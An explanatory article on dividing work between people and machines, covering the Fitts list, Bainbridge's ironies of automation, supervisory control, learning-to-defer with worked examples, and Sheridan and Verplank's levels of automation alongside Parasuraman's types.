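# Human-machine cooperation, levels of automation and the division of work between people and machines

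## The problem of dividing work between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. It belongs to human factors, also called ergonomics, the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it. Researchers took up the question in the early 1950s, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts and others asked what machines might take over in air traffic control. The question has since come up in cockpits, power stations, chemical plants, cars and hospitals, and lately with software agents that do office work.

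How to divide a job between people and machines matters only while machines can do some of it but not all, which is still the case. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) gave the example of electric power networks, which are highly automated but still need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend them. She observed that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator from the system. The operator is then left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little thought given to supporting them.

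### Automation, functions and tasks

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined automation as a machine carrying out a function that a human previously carried out. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses the same definition. The word also covers work that a person could do but never did. A function here means a piece of work described by what it achieves, whether a person or a machine does it.

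Driving to work shows the difference between a function and a task. The drive is a task because it has a goal of its own, which the driver intends to reach. It uses many functions, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front, staying in the lane, noticing a cyclist and choosing the route. Either the driver or adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, can keep the distance. One possible allocation has the cruise control keep the distance and a navigation program choose the route, while the driver steers and watches for cyclists.

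The functions in such a list are less separate than they look. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, sort driving into three nested layers: steering and braking from moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours. In a manually driven car, these layers depend closely on one another. How hard a driver brakes affects which hazards come up next, and the wish to take the next exit affects when the driver changes lane. Automating one function therefore changes the work that remains. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that the choice of what to automate needs care because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

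The division of work between a person and a machine can be fixed or can change during the task. The designer of a dishwasher decided once that a person would load the plates and the machine would wash them. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) write in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that one-time decisions like this characterised much of human factors work in the years after the Second World War. The idea of a changing division goes back at least to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, and in the 1980s several researchers proposed systems that would take on more work when the operator was busy and give it back later.

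The division of work between driver and car can now change in several ways. Switching on cruise control is a simple case of delegation, in which the driver makes the change. Emergency braking starts itself when a collision is close and can override the driver. De Winter and his co-authors also describe cars that change mode according to where they are, or that return control when they detect that the driver is distracted. A change made by the machine is usually called adaptive allocation.

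### Supervisory control

As machines take over more of the moment-to-moment work, the person's job tends towards supervisory control, which means setting goals, starting the machine, watching it and stepping in now and then. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explains the term by comparing the computer to a manager's staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results.

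The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of five steps:

1. plan what the machine should do
2. instruct it
3. monitor what it does and make small adjustments
4. intervene when necessary
5. learn from the result, so as to plan better next time

The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting alternate quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons take the longest to reach the planning stage. In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan adds diagnosing problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening.

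The simplest example in the workshop report is a lift. The doors close automatically, but an operator who sees a passenger about to step in can reverse them by pressing the "door open" button. A nuclear power plant is at the other extreme. In a severe abnormality, electronics trigger the main safety systems and the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions. The supervisor also manages less threatening failures entirely.

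Supervisors of large systems cannot be aware of everything that happens in them, and they see the process mostly through the computer's displays. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that how much supervisors check therefore depends on how trustworthy they think the machine is, whatever its actual reliability. An operator who distrusts a reliable system wastes time on checks and may do the job by hand.

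Bainbridge found it odd that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. If the computer processes more variables than a person can, and faster, nobody can check each decision as it is made. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

### Situations that keep changing

Supervisory control is hardest in a dynamic situation, one that keeps changing whether or not the operator acts. People and machines only partly control how a furnace, an aircraft or a patient under anaesthetic changes. A document in a text editor, by contrast, is static because it stays the same until someone types.

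This makes a fixed division of work difficult in two ways. The designer has to choose the division before knowing what will happen, so one that suits normal operation may work badly during a fault. And when work has to pass between people and machines, the process keeps running during the handover.

Bainbridge explained why the second difficulty is so hard to overcome. An experienced operator keeps in mind predictions about the process and decisions already made, more than raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic controller at once has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

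How much this matters depends on how fast the process moves and whether anyone can stop it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Operators can shut the process down manually if it can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the plant. An aircraft in flight is an awkward case because the crew cannot switch it off and must stabilise it instead.

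### What automation does to the person

Much of the evidence on how to divide work concerns how automation affects the people who work with it. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, proposed judging a design mainly by four of these effects: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

Mental workload is the effort a person needs to meet the demands of a task. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, with a second task that shows how much capacity the person has left, or with bodily signals such as heart rate. Automation is supposed to lower workload and usually does so in quiet periods, when there is little to do anyway. But it may raise workload sharply when something breaks, since even a minor incident in a plant can set off dozens of alarms. De Winter and colleagues therefore call the problem unbalanced workload.

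Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995, is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver passing a row of parked cars may see that one has its front wheels turned outwards, understand that it might pull out, and expect to have to brake. Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning and questioning the participant about it. People who only supervise a machine tend to look at less of the scene and may miss any of the three parts. But de Winter and colleagues cite driving experiments in which automation improved awareness, because motivated drivers used the attention it freed to look around.

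Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, so someone who rarely checks a device that hardly ever fails is not complacent. De Winter's group describe an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in which drivers who had used an automated system that never failed let a hazard come closer in a take-over scenario than drivers whose system worked half the time or who drove manually. The first group probably expected the car to deal with the hazard. In another study, people operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a decision aid. Those who followed the aid's wrong advice more often were also less likely to have checked the raw sensor data.

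Even people who distrust the machine can monitor it effectively for only a limited time. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which highly motivated observers could not keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

Loss of skill, or deskilling, is the decline of an ability that a person no longer practises. Bainbridge described how an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long time monitoring the plant instead of controlling it, the expert may handle it like a novice, but has to take over when something is wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. She also worried that the next generation of operators would monitor from the start and never acquire the skill.

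There is little direct evidence that people lose manual skills by relying on automation. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues reproduce, people who had learned to keep a model aeroplane on target returned after one or two years without practice. They did worse at first and recovered within about 15 minutes, though that would be a long time in an emergency. Comparisons of airline pilots suggest that those who land less often fly less well by hand, but the groups in one such study also flew different aircraft. To show that automation causes the loss of skill, researchers would have to persuade one group to give it up for a long period while another kept it.

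*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The study compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is worrying, but the examinations were not assigned at random, and a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, discusses both this study and a prospective trial in which endoscopists neither gained nor lost skill. Deskilling through AI is a plausible risk, but the evidence for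 it is still mixed.

Engineers and psychologists often call these problems being "out of the loop". The loop is the engineering control loop, in which a person or machine senses the state of a system, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. A 1972 patent for automated aircraft control already described leaving the controller out of the loop. Experiments over the following years found that pilots who were out of the manual loop were slower to notice changes in the aircraft's response and recovered less well. Later writers used the phrase loosely, some to mean that a driver's hands were off the wheel and others to mean that the person's mind was wandering.

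Merat and colleagues proposed distinguishing between physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. These states are regions on a continuum, so a driver who feels the steering system's forces through the wheel is still partly in the loop.

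In the article by Hancock and colleagues, the psychologist Christopher Wickens wrote that more automation is thought to improve routine performance and lower workload. It is also thought to make people check less and remember less about actions they did not choose themselves, so their awareness declines and they respond worse when the machine fails. Wickens added that this account may be too simple, since some studies have not found the expected losses.

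### Five views of the division

Most of the research described so far concerns interaction, in which a person and a machine exchange inputs and outputs but neither has to adjust to the other's goals. In cooperation, as the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc defined it, the parties' goals can interfere, and they manage that interference to make each other's work or the common task easier. A driver who sets a cruising speed is interacting with the car, while a lane-keeping system that eases off as the driver steers around a cyclist comes closer to cooperating.

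There are five main views of how to divide the work, each starting from a different question. In the oldest, which goes back to Fitts, the question is whether the person or the machine is better at each function. Parasuraman and colleagues ask how much should be automated, and at which stage of the work; their model refines a ten-level scale from 1978. Hoc asks whether the parties manage their effects on each other. In *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009) criticized earlier models for defining roles task by task and mainly by what the machine requires.

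Researchers who design for interdependence start from what each party needs from the other to do its part. Others want to keep the machine a tool, and they ask who stays in control. One of them, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), objected that a single scale of automation covers only situations in which more automation must mean less human control.

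## Giving each job to whoever does it better

Fitts's answer came out in 1951, in an 84-page report on future air traffic control that he edited and wrote with nine colleagues. It includes eleven statements about what people and machines each did better at the time. Human factors specialists call these statements the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprinted them. In shortened form they are:

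| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
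| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and leaves the rest to people. In an air traffic control centre, a computer would continuously calculate the distance between every pair of aircraft, and the controller would deal with a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin. Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build, and that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might also matter.

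### The case for comparing abilities

The obvious way to divide work between people and machines is by performance. If a machine performs a function faster, more accurately and more cheaply than a person, leaving it to the person makes the whole system worse. The exception is a function that gives the person something they need for their other work, such as practice.

Comparing abilities also gives the designer a definite answer. De Winter and Dodou point out that many later methods, such as flow charts, list factors to consider but don't determine whether to automate a given function. They also argue that the Fitts list describes fairly well what engineers have done. In most automated systems, computers collect the data and run the routine control, while operators diagnose faults, plan and decide. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the Fitts list and its variants were still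 the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) made an early attempt to measure the possible gain. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to technical work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the understanding of speech, but no two had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. It took him several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds to see what he needed to know. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

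Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. But the exact percentage hardly matters to his argument, since a computer could plainly do most of the searching, calculating and plotting better than he could. He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He also expected people to handle very unlikely situations, which matter because there are so many kinds that one of them is fairly likely to occur.

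A cruder rule, called the leftover rule, is to automate everything that can be automated and leave the rest to people. Licklider saw it in the large military and industrial control systems of his time, where operators mainly did what engineers could not feasibly automate. He described them as systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short.

When a machine can do a function but a person does it better, the Fitts list assigns the function to the person and the leftover rule assigns it to the machine. The leftover rule can save money, since a machine that is slightly worse than a person may be far cheaper. But because the rule ignores what people are good at, it leaves them with the arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge criticised.

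### Entries that have dated

The caution about future machines was justified. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that in some circumstances outperformed people at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general-knowledge questions. Machine learning had also given computers a form of inductive reasoning. De Winter and Dodou still thought the list was broadly correct, because operators of highly automated systems kept track of the bigger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising.

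That defence is much weaker in 2026. AI now matches or exceeds people on tasks with verifiable answers, from protein folding to Olympiad mathematics, as Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) write in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. Judgment might seem the safest of the six entries on the human side, partly because it is hard to test.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models choose which experiments to run in AI research and draw conclusions from the results. The test had eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI programmer, the same for everyone, carried it out and reported back, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end graphics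 processor.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, typically needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

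The models still had weaknesses. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a genuinely new component, though the experts' solutions had none either.

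The problems were also easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not tried the harder version.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. This is a real gap, but the test treats human opinion as the right answer, so a model that judged better than the researchers would also lose marks.

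"Judgment" therefore covers several functions, and machines have caught up with people on some sooner than on others. Anyone who divides work by ability now has to compare much narrower functions than Fitts did, and repeat the comparison when a new model comes out.

### Learning to defer

A computer can also compare itself with a person on each case as it arrives, and pass on the cases that the person is more likely to get right. Researchers call this learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who wanted to make joint decisions by people and AI more accurate and fairer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the standard mathematical treatment.

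The system has two parts. A classifier $h$ produces an answer for each case $x$. A rejector $r$ decides whether to use that answer, in which case $r(x)=0$, or to ask the person, in which case $r(x)=1$. Write $y$ for the correct answer and $m$ for the person's answer. The expected loss, in the form used in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\big]$$

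Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all cases, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The first term counts the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the cases the machine passes on.

Only one of the two terms applies to any given case, so the best rule can treat each case separately and choose whichever party has the lower chance of error. The machine does best by giving the most probable answer, and it is then right with probability $\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. The person is right with probability $P(m=y\mid x)$. The machine should therefore defer whenever

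$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

If there are several people to choose from, the case goes to the one most likely to be right, provided that person is more likely to be right than the machine. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) contains a proof of this. Asking someone takes time and money, so *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a threshold $c$, following a rule Chow published in 1970. The machine then defers only if its expected loss exceeds the person's by more than $c$.

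A person can beat even the best possible classifier, because the person may have information the classifier lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who has the patient's medical records while the AI has only the chest X-ray.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the system has to learn them from past cases. It needs both the person's answers and the correct ones, which are often hard to get. Training is also difficult because the loss jumps between 0 and 1, while the usual methods work by making many small improvements. Mozannar and Sontag replaced this loss with a smooth function that leads to the same best rule if there is enough data. Their method only requires adding an output layer to an existing model and changing the loss function.

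They also train the classifier and the rejector together, so the classifier can be fitted mainly to cases where the expert is less accurate, and the others can go to the expert. They expected this to help most when data are scarce or the model is small.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that a machine and a person can both handle the same stream of cases, of which 80% are routine. The figures are invented.

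| Kind of case | Share of all cases | Machine is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| Unusual | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the machine alone gets 760 routine and 120 unusual ones right, or 88% in total. The person alone gets 704 and 160 right, or 86.4%. If the machine handles the routine cases and the person handles the unusual ones, they get 760 and 160 right, or 92%. That is four percentage points better than the machine alone, even though the person is less accurate overall. Someone who compared only the individual totals would give every case to the machine and miss this gain.

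That figure assumes perfect routing. If the rejector instead misses a quarter of the unusual cases and sends a tenth of the routine ones to the person by mistake, the total falls to about 90.4%, assuming the misrouted cases are no harder or easier than others of their kind. The person's advantage on unusual cases is 20 percentage points, so if asking the person costs more than a fifth as much as an error, the machine should keep those cases as well.

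The person's accuracy on unusual cases also has to stay at 80%. The person reached that level while handling every kind of case, but now sees only the 200 unusual ones in each 1,000. If handling only unusual cases lowers the person's accuracy on them to 60%, the pair gets 760 of the 800 common cases and 120 of the 200 unusual ones right, for a total of 88%, the same as the machine alone. If the person's accuracy falls any further, the rule sends every case to the machine, and the person gets no practice.

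The rule assigns each case separately, so it does not account for the practice a case gives the person. A designer could add this by hand, for example by giving the person a tenth of the routine cases. That would mean about six fewer correct answers per 1,000 cases. If it were enough to keep the person at 80% on the unusual cases, the pair would score 91.4%. The evidence that automation erodes skill is mixed, so the fall to 60% is only an assumption. But anyone who uses learning to defer should keep measuring the person's accuracy after the division of work has changed.

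### Objections and replies

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the existing versions of the list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. He argued that if engineers describe a person's work in the terms they use for machines, they can build a machine to do it and no longer need the person. Comparing the two therefore leads designers to remove people from the system. Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complements, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

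De Winter and Dodou reply that the abilities the list assigns to people, such as inductive reasoning, are exactly those that nobody could describe mechanically. This was a good answer in 1951 but is a poor one now, because machine learning produces systems that can do things nobody has described step by step. Jordan was right that the human side of the list would shrink. But people and machines can be both complementary and comparable. In the example above, comparing them case by case shows that the person is worth keeping.

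Bainbridge's objection is more practical. In *Ironies of Automation* she wrote that assigning people and machines the tasks they are best at was "no longer sufficient", because it left out how the two would work together and how operators would keep their skill and motivation. Automation that removes the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in operator training, because operators rarely get to intervene.

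She also described a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to the work. A capable person and a capable computer may therefore do worse together than their separate scores suggest, and experiments on people working with AI have often found the same.

Operators can also lose motivation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought a very boring job with great responsibility was one of the worst kinds, especially if the operator had no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility required.

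Some human strengths on the list may be bad ones to copy in a machine. Some versions of the list credit people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because automatic control can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can correct it.

De Winter and Dodou answer that Fitts and his co-authors had foreseen most of this. In their 1951 report, Fitts and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. They noted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand, and they recommended giving operators active work to keep them alert. These warnings show that the group was not naive, but they are a weaker defence of the list itself, because a designer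 who uses only its eleven statements will not see them.

Bainbridge proposed remedies rather than concluding that designers should stop allocating functions. One was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impossible. In the example, the routine cases set aside for practice serve the same purpose.

Dekker and Woods (2002) objected more radically in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. They rejected what critics call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argued that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker later wrote that using a strength of computers to replace a human weakness creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Dekker and Woods therefore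 wanted designers to ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" instead of asking who does what. Hoc also objected to fixed lists.

The criticism applies directly to learning to defer, which takes the person's accuracy as given when the new division of work may change it. But designers can't really drop the question of who does what, because every finished system divides the work somehow, whether or not anyone thought about it. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of complementarity do not settle whether to automate a particular function, and are hard to test. They cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that anyone who wants to work with engineers must keep a concrete interest in function allocation. Dekker and Woods's point is a better reason to measure people's performance again after the machine is introduced than to stop comparing people with machines.

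De Winter and Dodou defend the list only as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers have automated. In this role, they say, it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. They find the theory plausible, simple, easy to understand and widely applicable, but admit that it ignores fatigue, job satisfaction, differences between individuals and changes in the division of work over time. They argue that more detailed models include some of these factors but each cover only a narrow situation. One such model, for timing the messages that a car shows its driver, used intricate workload calculations that might not hold outside the laboratory.

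However, if the list explains only what engineers have done, its success does not show that they were right to do it. Some of them may also have used the list to decide what to automate. In 1962 Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The list also assigns each function wholly to one side. The 1951 report was less rigid about this, and described four possible arrangements for air traffic control:

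- fully automatic control
- automatic control that a person monitors
- semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions
- control by people, with machines to analyse, transmit and display the data

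## Choosing a type and a level of automation

Two of the four arrangements in the 1951 report lie between fully automatic control and control by people. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided the same range into ten levels. Many later scales derive from theirs, although they designed it for undersea robots and applied it to one decision at a time.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

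*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews ways for people to control vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects under water. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often mechanical arms, that a person controls from a distance.

Divers were reaching the greatest depths at which they could work, and diving was dangerous and expensive. Engineers could automate an undersea job that never changed, but many jobs were different each time, and nobody could yet build a robot to do those alone. Controlling every movement from the surface was awkward too. A vehicle without a cable has to exchange signals by sound, which carries little information and takes more than a second to travel two kilometres through water. So it made sense to give the vehicle's computer some of the work and leave the planning to a person.

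T. L. Brooks was building such a system at MIT around that time. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided a mechanical arm to the nut and pressed a button. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set force meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

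This is neither manual control nor full automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank had proposed levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In plain words, their ten levels are:

| Level | The person's part | The computer's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the options, chooses one and hands it over | Carries it out |
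| 2 | Asks for options, chooses one and starts it | Finds the options |
| 3 | Chooses an option, which need not be the one suggested, and starts it | Finds the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Decides whether to do what the computer has chosen | Finds the options and chooses an action |
| 5 | Approves the action or refuses it | Chooses an action and starts it if the person approves |
| 6 | Can stop the action before it starts | Chooses an action, announces it in good time and starts it unless the person objects |
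| 7 | Asks for the job and always gets a report | Does the whole job and reports what it did |
| 8 | Asks for the job, and for a report if one is wanted | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Asks for the job and may get a report | Does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | May get a report | Determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to report |

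### What the short version left out

Most readers know the scale as a list with one line per level, mainly describing what the computer does. The original table had separate columns for human and computer functions. It divided each level into small steps, such as requesting options and selecting, approving and starting an action, and used arrows to show how work passed between the human and the computer.

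At level 5, for example, the person makes a request, and the computer finds the options and selects one. If the person approves the selection, the computer starts the action. The arrows showed that the person has to read the proposal, judge it and reply, which takes time and needs a suitable display. This work is easy to overlook in the usual one-line version, in which the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves, although that version makes it clear who has the final word.

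The wording of the levels has also changed. In the 1978 version, the person at level 1 did everything up to handing the job to the computer, because someone on a ship can't turn a nut on the sea bed by hand. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, keeps this idea in its version. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 version, the computer at level 1 gives no help at all.

Level 3 varies even more. In Sheridan and Verplank's list, the computer suggests one option. In the 2000 version, it narrows the options down to a few, and in a version for air traffic controllers on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, it ranks them. Two experiments at "level 3" may therefore have tested quite different machines, so anyone comparing them has to check which list the experimenters used.

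### Four types of automation

The ten levels cover choosing an action and carrying it out, but much useful automation operates before anyone chooses one. For example, radar detects aircraft that a controller could not see, and a trend display shows where a temperature is heading.

Parasuraman and colleagues therefore kept the ten levels for decisions and added the other stages of the work. They started from a simple account of how people handle information: a person senses something, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. A machine can take over part of each stage, which gives four types of automation:

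- Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. At a low level, a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At a higher level, the system sorts what it finds or highlights some of it, and at a higher level still it hides everything it classes as unimportant.
- Information analysis is drawing conclusions from the data. A simple form extends a trend into the future. A more advanced one combines several measurements into a single value or summary.
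- Decision selection is choosing among possible actions. An airliner's ground proximity warning system, which recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot can ignore, is at level 4. Parasuraman and colleagues put a system for combat aircraft that flies the manoeuvre itself at level 7.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples the pages does more of this than one that leaves them in a pile.

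In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had divided the work in a similar way. Their experiment on a simulated control task used ten levels that differed in whether the person or the computer monitored, generated options, selected one and implemented it.

Each type of automation has its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. Two profiles put together from Parasuraman and colleagues' air traffic control examples show the difference. The ratings are rough because only decisions have a ten-level scale.

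| Type | Controller with information aids | Automated hand-off to the next sector |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Medium: the flight list puts urgent aircraft first and highlights possible problems | Low: the radar scans in a fixed pattern |
| Analysis | Medium: a display projects one aircraft's approach path onto that of another landing on a converging runway | Low: the controller judges when an aircraft should change sectors |
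| Decision | Level 1: the controller decides | Level 1: the controller decides |
| Action | Low: the controller instructs the pilot by radio | High: one key press transfers responsibility for the aircraft |

Both systems are at level 1 on the decision scale, but they help with different work and go wrong in different ways. If the flight list puts a dangerous pair of aircraft near the bottom, the controller may look at them too late. The hand-off software doesn't affect where the controller looks, but it will transfer the wrong aircraft as quickly as the right one.

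### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues built a design procedure on these profiles:

1. Identify which types of automation the system could use.
2. Choose a level for each type.
3. Judge the result by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and adjust the levels.
4. Judge the adjusted design by secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost.
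5. Repeat the process until the types and levels hold up.

The effects on the operator come first because a machine that performs well by itself can still perform badly with the person who has to use it.

Suppose a designer wants to help controllers resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. All four types of automation could be useful. The system could collect the aircraft's positions, predict which pairs will come too close, choose a turn for one aircraft in each pair and send the instruction to the cockpit. The designer might start with high levels of automation for acquisition and analysis and level 6 for decisions, so that the computer sends the instruction unless the controller objects within 20 seconds.

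Next, the designer tests this with controllers in a simulator and measures their workload and situation awareness. The designer includes a few deliberately bad turns among the good ones to see how carefully the controllers check them. Loss of skill takes longer to appear, so the designer would have to switch the system off after some months of use and see how well the controllers manage without it.

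If the controllers let most of the bad turns through, the designer could lower the decision level to 5, where the system acts only with their approval. But approving every turn might overload them in heavy traffic. The designer could then try level 4, or keep level 6 for minor conflicts only, and test again.

The secondary criteria may change the design once more. Predictions could be less reliable for climbing aircraft, because the computer may not know their weight, which affects how fast they climb. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that reliable systems could justify high levels of automation in acquiring and analysing information. They still wanted operators to have access to the raw data, since sensors and predictions are never perfect. On a controller's screen, this favours highlighting the important aircraft over hiding the others.

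Two designers could follow these steps and end up with different systems. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted this and did not want anyone to treat the model as a formula that prescribes what to automate. For instance, the procedure includes no rule for how much loss of situation awareness a given fall in workload would justify, so someone has to judge that for each system.

### High-risk decisions

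Their most specific advice is about decisions. They defined the risk of a decision as the harm an error would cause multiplied by its probability. When the risk is low, they considered even level 10 suitable, because operators who had to approve every trivial choice would have no time for more important ones.

When the risk is high and a person is expected to take over if the automation fails, they advised against high levels of decision automation (roughly level 6 and above). They warned that such levels can cause poor situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and said the designer should have to show that the design will not cause these problems.

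A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the computer chooses wrongly, $m$ the probability that the person fails to correct the mistake in time, and $C$ the cost if nobody does. The expected loss from the computer's mistakes is then

$$R = p \times m \times C$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer chooses a bad turn in 1% of conflicts. At level 4, controllers decide whether to use each turn and miss one bad turn in ten, so one conflict in 1,000 goes wrong. At level 7, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and controllers fail to correct half of the bad turns in time, so five conflicts in 1,000 go wrong. To make level 7 as safe as level 4, engineers would have to cut the computer's error rate from 1% to 0.2%. The calculation leaves out a disadvantage of level 4, which is that controllers also reject some good turns. But it shows why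 a more reliable computer can make a worse system if its operators catch fewer of its errors.

Parasuraman and colleagues made an exception for when people have no time to act. If sensors detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core automatically and stop the reaction. In the formula, $m$ is then close to 1 no matter how involved the operators are, so keeping them in the decision only causes delay.

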